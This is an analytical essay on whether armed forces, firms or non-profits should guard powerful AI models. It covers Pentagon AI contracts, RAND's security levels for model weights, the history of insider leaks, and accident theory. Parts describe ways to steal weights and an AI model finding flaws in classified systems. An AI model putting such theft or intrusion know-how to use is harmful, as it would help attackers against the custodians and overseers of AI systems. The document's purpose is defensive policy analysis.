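# Would a Military Be the Best Custodian of a Powerful AI Technology, Compared with Private Firms and Non-profits?

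## The question and the argument for a military custodian

The custodian of a technology is the body that physically holds it, guards it and decides who may use it. States have always been the custodians of nuclear weapons, but the custodians of the most capable AI models are a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which train the models and sell access to them. Many people who work on AI expect later models to be transformative, meaning that they would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of these people doubt that a company should hold such models. One alternative is the military, which raises the question of whether a state's armed forces would guard and use transformative AI better than a firm or a non-profit would.

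A custodian of AI mostly guards a file containing a model's weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given enough computers. The most important weights are those of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Several firms hope to go further and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

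### Four powers and four candidates

Custody involves several powers that different bodies can hold. Possession means having the weights on machines one controls. Operation means running and maintaining the model and setting its safety filters. Authority over use is the power to decide who may use the model and for what purpose. Oversight is the power to inspect all of this and to impose consequences. A full custodian holds the first three powers. Oversight should belong to a separate body, because self-inspection alone is a weak check.

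OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon show how far possession, operation and authority over use can be separated. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) says the company provides its models only through the cloud, keeps its own safety software around them and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. So OpenAI retains possession and much of the operation. It is less clear who has authority over use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. Yet in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within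 180 days, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026). These statements don't make clear who prevails if the law permits something that OpenAI's terms forbid.

An argument for giving a military one of these powers often doesn't support giving it the others. An army might, for example, be excellent at guarding a file but poor at deciding who should use it.

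The question compares the military with private firms and non-profits, but a civilian state agency must also be considered, because most arguments for taking AI away from companies support control by the state, not specifically by the military. The United States put its atomic programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission after the Second World War. For AI, PJ Media's *Who Should Control AI's Most Disruptive Tools?* describes and rejects a proposal by the entrepreneur Charles Jennings to send every frontier model through a national laboratory with expert staff and the power to block its release. This would give the laboratory less than full custody, but a civilian body could take on the other powers too. If such an agency could do everything that people hope for from the military, the argument for a military custodian would only be an argument for state control.

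### Who holds frontier models in late 2026

Companies currently train and guard frontier models. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A non-profit custodian is mostly hypothetical. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, but no charity today trains and guards a frontier model with its own resources. Some developers, including the Chinese firm DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, which leaves those models without a custodian.

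The US military rents AI from private firms, which keep ownership of the model weights. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) is based on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The firms agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and all four agreements provide for the company and the military to share information with each other. The firms and the military therefore have a closer relationship than an ordinary seller and customer.

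These deals have produced two channels. For everyday work, the department announced the GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. For secret work, the department announced agreements in May 2026 with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". Senator Elizabeth Warren considers oversight of both channels thin. In her July letter, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), she questions how the department guards against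 misuse and what it tells Congress.

Anthropic is missing from the eight. It refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic announced discounted terms for agencies in all three branches of the federal government, and Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that the Pentagon's designation still stands. The military and civilian government can therefore want different things from the same company in the same month.

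### The argument in seven premises

The case for a military custodian is easiest to examine when its parts stand separately.

1. The technology is so dangerous that guarding it outweighs the gains from commercial or open access.
2. Militaries guard secrets better than firms and charities do.
3. Militaries handle dangerous systems more safely.
4. Their purpose, the defence of the country, is closer to the public good than profit is, and they have means that charities lack.
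5. They answer to elected leaders and will not turn on them.
6. They have the better right to hold the technology.
7. No other arrangement does better.

These claims support giving a military different powers. Better secrecy would justify giving it possession of the weights, and a better safety record would justify letting it run the model. Only the claims about purpose, obedience and right bear on whether it should decide what the model is for. The argument also depends heavily on premise 7, because showing that an army is a better custodian than a company does not show that it is better than a civilian agency, or than a scheme in which several bodies hold one power each.

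The argument also depends heavily on which country's military would be the custodian. Premise 5 is at least arguable for the United States, where the armed forces have never removed a government, but not for a country whose generals have done so twice in living memory. American evidence on the other premises may not apply elsewhere either.

### Who argues for what

Hardly anyone defends all seven premises for the armed forces specifically, and most of the writers cited in support of military control want something else.

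Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest statement of the argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running an AGI project. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and the power. He thought the army might employ the researchers but did not expect it to. His model was the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between cloud providers, labs and the government. He notes in a footnote that private companies are allowed to make parts of nuclear weapons but never to possess a finished one, so his project would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction.

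Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, that the project is coming whether or not anyone likes it. But he clearly also thinks it is the best option available, and his reasons match the seven premises fairly closely. He argues that foreign spies will steal the weights from any startup, and that commercial rivals will race when they should slow down. He thinks neither a chief executive nor a non-profit board should control what amounts to a nuclear arsenal, whereas the American constitution, courts and generals' habit of refusing illegal orders have been tested for centuries. He is much less sure about safety, and admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. These arguments support state direction of a project staffed largely by companies. To support custody by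 the armed forces, he would also have to argue that soldiers should be the part of the state in charge, and he does not.

Others in this debate also speak of government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national effort, notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and examines what would make that less dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, remarked in 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but added that this seemed unlikely on the current course. This is a striking concession from the head of a leading lab, but he made it in passing, offered no plan, and did not specify which part of government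 he had in mind.

In *A retired general's warning*, Robert Dees (2026) complains that the Pentagon buys access to AI without controlling it, which gives a few unaccountable firms an effective veto over how the country fights. He wants the government to invest in open-source or open-weight models that it and its closest allies can inspect, adapt and deploy without asking permission, while keeping the private sector as a source of innovation. He wants the armed forces to have authority over the models they use and a copy to run, but he does not ask them to keep the technology from everyone else. If "open" has its usual meaning, his plan conflicts with premise 1, because nobody guards a model whose weights anyone can download.

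Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, writes from the opposite side of politics. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), says the owners should get no compensation. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give national defence first claim on what private industry makes. Under the plan he set out in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (November 2025), when the AI bubble bursts and the firms ask for rescue, the government would set contract prices barely above confiscation, and the military would take operational control of the data centres while the owners went to court.

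Ackerman concedes that the law may not go that far. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, says in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government has ever used the act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe. Under Ackerman's plan, soldiers would carry out the seizure, but the public would own what they seized. He hopes this would help turn the surveillance and AI industry away from defence work.

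Some advocates of public ownership propose milder forms that don't involve the military. Senator Bernie Sanders argues for a half share in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. This would give the public money and votes, but the companies could keep the model weights. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for nationalised labs that would serve society's needs and stop pursuing AGI.

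The Pentagon is not asking to be the custodian of AI. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, answered "I hope not" in September 2026 when an interviewer asked whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also warned against leaving too much power with a small group of AI executives. He evidently sees no contradiction in wanting to use the technology without owning it.

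### Is AI more like a bomb or like electricity?

The whole argument depends on premise 1, because if the technology does not need that kind of guarding, it hardly matters who would guard it best. Aschenbrenner classes AGI as "more like nukes than the internet". He answers the objection that AI has countless peaceful uses by noting that nuclear technology had them too.

The best objection to military custody compares AI to electricity. Every modern weapon depends on electricity, and a country without it would lose any war, yet no government ever ran a Manhattan Project for it. Private firms likewise make steel, explosives and computers, and the military is one customer among many. Governments could allow this because the secret part of a weapon comes late in its production. A rival with plenty of electricity still cannot build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers, so the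 state restricts the last few steps and leaves the rest open. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state controls nearly the whole chain. On this view, a frontier model is a raw input that becomes a military asset only when somebody combines it with secret data, special software and trained staff, which armed forces already know how to protect.

The Pentagon's experience in 2026 fits this picture. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Michael says the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September and that users of its Maven system like the replacements better, though he has an interest in saying so. Still, a customer that can change suppliers within months is buying something more like a utility than a warhead. An unnamed official in the same article complained that work that takes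 20 minutes with Claude at home takes four hours on government systems. The difference came from the government portal, which would not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

The comparison fails in two ways, though. First, unlike a power station, a model can be stolen whole by copying its weights, and the owner may not notice. Second, turning the bare model into a weapon for breaking into computers takes very little secret work. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. PJ Media, citing other outlets, also reports that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank executives to prepare for it, and that Switzerland's financial regulator judged that its uncontrolled release would be a systemic risk. The objection should also weaken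 as models improve, because the argument concerns an AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and such an AI could do much of the integration itself.

Premise 1 also fails to distinguish publishing a model's weights from selling its answers. Once the weights are published, nobody can guard them again. Firms sell answers every day while keeping the weights locked away, and this commercial access is dangerous only where the answers themselves are, as they would be if a stranger asked Mythos how to hack into a bank. Outside such cases, withholding AI deprives people of real benefits. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every big technological revolution has produced calls for central control on grounds of safety and security. That history is a reason to ask for specific evidence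 of danger, which now exists for cyberattacks.

So the premise holds in a narrower form than its wording suggests. Some models need strict guarding because their weights alone would give a thief a serious weapon, and they need it for as long as rivals lack an equivalent. Aschenbrenner himself expects models a couple of years behind the frontier to be freely available, so any one model would need guarding only for a limited time. The need for a guard also doesn't settle who the guard should be. A company decided to hold Mythos back without any order from the state, and the argument that a military would do better has to rest on the other six premises.

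## Keeping advanced AI from thieves and spies

Premise 2 is that militaries guard secrets better than firms and charities do. It combines the claim that private custodians cannot keep out the most capable spies with the claim that a military custodian could. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the obvious target, because a thief who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief's main difficulty is that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a custodian who keeps them on a few machines can watch for large outgoing transfers.

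Training methods are harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an employee can give away an important one in a short conversation. A rival who learns the methods can train models of its own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its work on weights, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about human sources, including staff who talk too freely at conferences. Network defences cannot stop an employee from taking the knowledge to a competitor.

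The computing sites need protection from sabotage as well as theft, and they are impossible to hide. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that a large AI data centre draws as much power as a small city and that satellites can easily track it. An army would have as much trouble as a company hiding where it trains a frontier model.

The possible thieves range from hobbyists to states. RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including bribery, an armed break-in, and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device. States differ from criminals mainly in patience and resources. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. A state can also spend years building tools and then use them on many targets, so each attack takes little extra effort.

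### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their answers to define five levels of security for model weights. Each level matches a class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multi-factor authentication, software updates, access logs |
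| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software between users and weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
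| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Because the weights are so large, the limit on outgoing data at level 4 can make them slow to steal. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, for example, copying out a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days, which gives the guards time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail against a good attacker and get in the way of legitimate work.

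Even level 5 requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. No product on the market could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Custodians would need new hardware that lets people query a model but prevents its weights from leaving. Protecting training methods at the top two levels takes measures such as shielded rooms, background checks to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly think a company may be unable to put some of these in place without the state.

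The experts disagreed most about these top levels. Some believed the measures at level 3 would be enough to stop everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, moving the weights to a military base would not protect them from such an operation either, and the choice of custodian would matter only for keeping out weaker thieves.

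Developers' own claims stop well short of level 5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted a stricter security standard, ASL-3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies but not states that single out the company for attack. That roughly corresponds to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised in 2025, sets targets using RAND's levels, none higher than level 4. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a target is weaker evidence than an audit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about training methods in 2026, thought that most frontier developers might already have many of the measures at the lower levels, and that an ordinary company could probably reach level 3. So the first half of premise 2 looks right. Companies can plausibly keep out criminals, but there is little reason to think they can keep out the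 best state agencies.

### What a military can add

A military can offer five things that a company mostly lacks.

- **Vetting.** Investigators with legal powers can look into an applicant's finances, travel and foreign contacts.
- **Classified networks.** These are separate from the internet, and the people who run them have long experience of attacks by states.
- **Guarded sites.** A company can hire guards, but it cannot hold off an armed assault.
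- **Counterintelligence.** A firm can watch its own staff, while a state can also intercept the messages of the people who are trying to recruit them.
- **Criminal penalties.** Passing defence secrets to a foreign government can bring a life sentence in the United States.

Part of a military's advantage in counterintelligence is speed. In October 2008 a five-person team found 1,500 pieces of Russian malware on a classified Defense Department system. Keith Alexander, who then ran the National Security Agency (NSA), the department's signals-intelligence agency, said the breach was contained and patched within 42 hours, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026). "No one else in the world could have done that," he said. Alexander is not a neutral judge, and the malware had still got into a classified network, but few companies could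 have matched the response.

Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Criminal law also protects companies, since stealing a trade secret for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. Vetting could exclude many of the foreign researchers American AI labs rely on, because security clearances normally require citizenship. A rule based on nationality disrupted Anthropic's service in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered the company to keep foreign nationals away from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered even Anthropic's own employees, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply.

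Most of the list is also not unique to the armed forces. The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States, and the Energy Department, a civilian body, guards the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. A civilian agency could therefore offer nearly everything on the list, but a non-profit could not, and it would probably struggle even more than a company to pay for level 4.

A military custodian's largest advantage may be that it has no customers. A company that sells answers to millions of people has to keep working copies of the weights on machines that the internet can reach, whereas a military can keep its machines offline. But the armed forces would keep this advantage only if they used the model sparingly. An army that served its best model as widely as the GenAI.mil portal serves commercial ones would recreate much of the exposure military custody was supposed to remove.

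### The record of leaks

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for a military AI project, because the US Army ran it in secret. Soviet spies still infiltrated it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, was passing on the project's secrets by early 1944, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Vetting failed to catch him because the British had cleared him despite reports that he was a communist, and the Americans accepted their word. He confessed in January 1950, about six years after he began spying on the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, tried to limit each worker's knowledge to what the job required, but this could not have stopped Fuchs, whose job was to work on the part of the bomb that the Soviets most wanted to understand.

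Other spies besides Fuchs went undetected for years. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviets in late 1944, and investigators identified him about six years later. David Greenglass, a soldier who made parts for the bomb there, was not caught until 1950. The army deserves some credit for exposing Fuchs and Hall, because a codebreaking programme it started in 1943 decoded the Soviet cables that identified them. But by the time the codebreakers succeeded, the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the American bomb.

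Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied several hundred thousand military reports and diplomatic cables in early 2010. She needed some of them for her work, but she had access to far more on the network. The computers could also write to removable discs, and nobody was watching for bulk copying. She had been copying files for four to five months when she confided in a stranger online, who told the authorities.

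Edward Snowden worked for private contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million documents and that his mass copying began in mid-2012. As a system administrator, he had far more access than an ordinary user, and officials said afterwards that his site had not yet installed newer software for detecting insider threats. The NSA learned of the copying only after he had left the country and newspapers began publishing in June 2013, nearly a year after he started. His case shows that having contractors work at a government site doesn't solve the problem of whom to trust, which matters for any AI project that companies would largely staff.

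The warning system worked in the case of Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, but people ignored the warnings. Superiors caught him taking notes on classified material in September 2022 and told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some of them had deliberately not reported him to security officials. He had been sharing secrets with an online chat group for more than a year before the documents spread and the press noticed, in April 2023.

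Leaked hacking tools are more like stolen model weights than leaked reports are, because whoever gets the tools can use them at once. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools it had obtained from the NSA. Other attackers built one of them into WannaCry, malware that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. The CIA, a civilian agency, lost an archive of its hacking tools in 2016 and found out only when WikiLeaks published material from it in March 2017. The agency's internal review concluded that the CIA might still not have known about the loss if the thief had secretly given the archive to another state instead.

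That conclusion probably applies to the whole record. Leakers reveal themselves when they publish, but a spy who copies a file for a foreign government has good reason to hide it. Many of RAND's government experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public cases are therefore a biased sample, and no one can say how many others there are.

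This record is not as bad as it may look, though. Millions of Americans hold security clearances, and the few famous leakers are a small proportion of them. Manning and Teixeira also used networks that the government had built for sharing information widely. A custodian that gave only a few dozen people access to the weights would find it much easier to prevent leaks. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access that much, although others thought it unnecessary or unworkable.

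Companies have done no better. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing incidents at Meta and the French firm Mistral. According to a federal indictment, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022, and Google did not discover this until the end of 2023. That delay was longer than in the Manning and Snowden cases, but much shorter than in the Fuchs case. States and companies have both lost secrets mostly through people they trusted. The state probably does better against outside hackers, but its record gives little reason to expect it to do much better against insiders.

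### What the NSA's chief is supposed to have said about Mythos

A remark by Senator Mark Warner at a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 seems to undermine premise 2 completely. He said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source. Taken literally, this would mean that anyone with a good enough model could already break into the networks a military custodian would rely on.

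Rudd does not seem to have said this in public. Warner was reporting what he had heard from Rudd, and the NSA declined to comment, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An unnamed US official confirmed to the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. But this official's account was weaker than Warner's. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time.

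The claim became stronger as it spread. Shashank Joshi, the *Economist* journalist whose article spread the quotation widely, later wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". Straight Arrow News reports that he thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he regretted leaving out those caveats. Social media users described the test as a hack of the NSA. Even Miotti's essay in Persuasion says that Rudd "confirmed" the claim, which goes beyond anything Rudd is known to have said publicly.

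The test still gives reason to doubt that classified systems are secure, because authorised testers with a commercial model quickly found flaws that the state's own defenders had apparently missed. It doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same. An outsider would first have to get into the networks, and neither Warner nor the official said whether the testers began inside them. RAND's level 5 also requires much stricter isolation than an ordinary classified network provides, because many people need to use an ordinary network every day.

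The test also gives the military a reason to want a copy of such a model. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic. An agency that had the weights could have kept looking for flaws, but it would still have needed to repair them, and repairs carry risks. One internal NSA system for sharing classified information went down during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the outage was not a cyberattack and linked it to the patching of newly found flaws, according to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*.

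### One target or several

Supporters of a single national project also argue that it would leave only one site to secure, whereas a foreign spy can now target the weakest of several companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the argument that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and closer access to the government's best protection.

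Suppose that each of n developers has an independent chance p of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 34% for four developers with a 10% risk each. A single site would be safer even if spies concentrated on it and tripled its risk to 30%. These numbers are only illustrative, and real breaches would not be independent, because the developers buy similar chips and software. If a single flaw would expose all four companies at once, having four of them adds less risk than the formula implies, which weakens the case for merging them.

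Forethought gives several reasons why the single site might still be less secure. It would be a more valuable target, so it would attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. Some risks also grow with the number of people and buildings rather than the number of organisations, so a very large project could have more weak points than the companies it replaced. Forethought concludes that the weights would be harder to steal but that rivals would try harder to steal them, and it does not know which effect would be larger. It suspects centralising would do more to keep the technology from weaker groups than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

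Spreading advanced AI across several companies makes theft more likely. If four companies have models of similar quality, a thief who steals the weights of any one model gets nearly everything worth having, however well the other three companies protect theirs. Having several companies does limit the damage from sabotage, because an enemy who wrecks one company's data centre leaves the others running, while an enemy who wrecks the only one stops the whole country's work. It also gives some protection to training methods. A merged project would pool every lab's discoveries, so one well-placed spy could steal all of them unless the project kept its teams apart, which would slow the research that the merger was meant to speed up.

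This argument supports having few sites for thieves and spies to target, but it doesn't show who should run them. A company could hold the only frontier model in a country, and a military could keep copies at six bases. Premise 2 therefore needs a separate argument that soldiers should guard the sites.

### Protection without a change of custodian

Companies can receive much of the state's protection while keeping custody of the technology. American defence firms have for decades worked on classified projects under government security rules, with cleared staff, approved buildings and official inspections. Lockheed built the F-117 stealth aircraft this way. It first flew in 1981, and the air force did not acknowledge its existence until 1988. This suggests that private ownership does not by itself make a secret unsafe.

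Forethought suggests two ways to apply this to AI. The government could provide strong security to several developers, or it could set a very high standard and leave them to meet it, expecting the potential profits from AI to persuade them to pay. The two approaches could be combined, with the state doing the vetting, warning companies about particular spies and testing their defences, while the companies pay for the buildings and hardware. Some government expertise has already moved to the private sector. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until 2024, joined OpenAI's board that year.

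Under this arrangement, a company can lose its protection if it falls out with the government. The Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in the same year that intelligence agencies were testing its model. The government may also be tempted to copy the weights it is protecting. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operations against domestic targets. In such a country, inviting the state to guard the weights may be the quickest way to lose control of them, and the American precedent of the trusted contractor is a poor guide.

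The hardest conflict is between security and sales. A defence contractor has one main customer and can keep its secrets in a locked building, but an AI company earns its money by letting the public use the models it has to protect. Until someone builds hardware that can serve a model to millions without exposing its weights, a company cannot sell its best model widely and also meet level 5. Most models do not need level 5. For the few that do, the government could pay the company to keep the weights offline, so the company would lose its customers for those models but keep custody of them. Premise 2 is therefore a good argument for state protection of the most dangerous models, but it supports military possession only where companies refuse that protection or cannot be trusted to keep to its terms.

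## Preventing accidents with dangerous technology

A custodian that prevents theft can still cause a disaster by accident. Premise 3 is that militaries handle dangerous systems more safely than firms or non-profits do. Armed forces have looked after nuclear weapons, reactors and lethal germs for decades, so they have a long safety record to examine. AI companies have a much shorter record, which events in 2026 badly damaged.

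### Two theories of accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows the last too quickly for people to intervene. Every large system has small faults, and in a system with both properties some of them will eventually combine to cause a serious accident. One of Perrow's main examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, where a minor fault grew into a crisis because the operators misunderstood what the reactor was doing.

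Other researchers wondered why some organisations hardly ever failed when Perrow's theory seemed to predict they would. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe what they saw aboard American aircraft carriers. The ships performed very well even though jets took off and landed on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs, many of the sailors were about 20, and nearly the whole crew changed every forty months.

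The researchers put this down to habits that few outsiders would expect in a military. Even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flights without asking anyone, and is not punished for a false alarm. Before each landing, separate teams set the four engines that will absorb the plane's momentum, and up to a dozen people listen in for wrong settings. By April 1987 the crews of the *Enterprise* had made about a million of these settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. They also trained continually, even on deployment. High-reliability theory, which generalises from cases like this one, holds that an organisation can run a hazardous technology almost without accidents if it puts safety first, checks everything more than once and keeps practising.

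The evidence for this theory is narrow, because the researchers picked organisations that already seemed reliable and studied only parts of them. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that flight operations are one of an aircraft carrier's many tasks and do not necessarily represent the rest. Organisations can also lose their reliability quickly. In February 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese training ship and killed nine people. Two of the crew had not questioned their captain, although their jobs required it. APSF (2003), a foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, argues that a reliable culture had become unreliable within hours.

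The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He found a series of close calls in formerly secret archives, even though nobody doubted the need to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion and there was plenty of money to do it. Those conditions should have favored high-reliability theory. Sagan's summary of the research, *Limits of safety*, offers three explanations. Extra safety devices often shared a hidden weakness, so a single cause could disable several of them. In tightly coupled systems, one failure quickly set off others. And people learned less from mistakes because they were protecting their own interests.

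During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an American base mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Somebody had wired the alarm wrongly at another base, so it sent pilots there to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them on the runway. An alarm that the air force had installed for protection had nearly caused planes to take off with nuclear weapons.

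High-reliability theory predicts that a military holding AI would have few accidents once its operators had enough time, money and practice, provided that junior staff could stop the work. Perrow's theory predicts serious accidents under any custodian if the system is both complex and tightly coupled. A frontier model is already complex in his sense, because even its developers cannot fully explain its behaviour, and an army that connected it to weapons or live networks would make it tightly coupled as well. On this theory, the best protection would be to keep the model disconnected and slow to act. Armed forces usually want the opposite, because a weapon that takes a long time to get ready may be useless when they need it.

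### The military record

The US Navy's reactor programme is the best evidence for premise 3. Since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in 1955, the navy has run its reactors for a combined total of more than 6,000 years and reports no reactor accidents. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme until 1982, interviewed its officers himself and demanded rigorous technical training. His successors serve for eight years, much longer than most officers stay in a post.

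It is harder to say how much of this success is due to the military. The navy runs the programme jointly with the civilian Energy Department, and private companies designed the reactors. Other armed forces did worse with similar technology. An experimental US Army reactor in Idaho exploded in January 1961, killing its three operators, and a Soviet submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling in 1985, killing ten people. The navy's reactors are also not a tested case of high-reliability theory. Soule, who worked on carriers' propulsion plants, notes in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* that the original researchers did not study those plants. The record looks like the achievement of one unusual organisation, which other parts of the same military did not match.

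The nuclear weapons record is much less reassuring. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The break-up triggered mechanical steps that normally required a person. One bomb came down by parachute and went through much of its arming sequence, but a single switch, still set to "safe", prevented a detonation. The other fell freely, so its main battery never started. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) adds that the impact turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but, luckily, also broke the switch's contacts.

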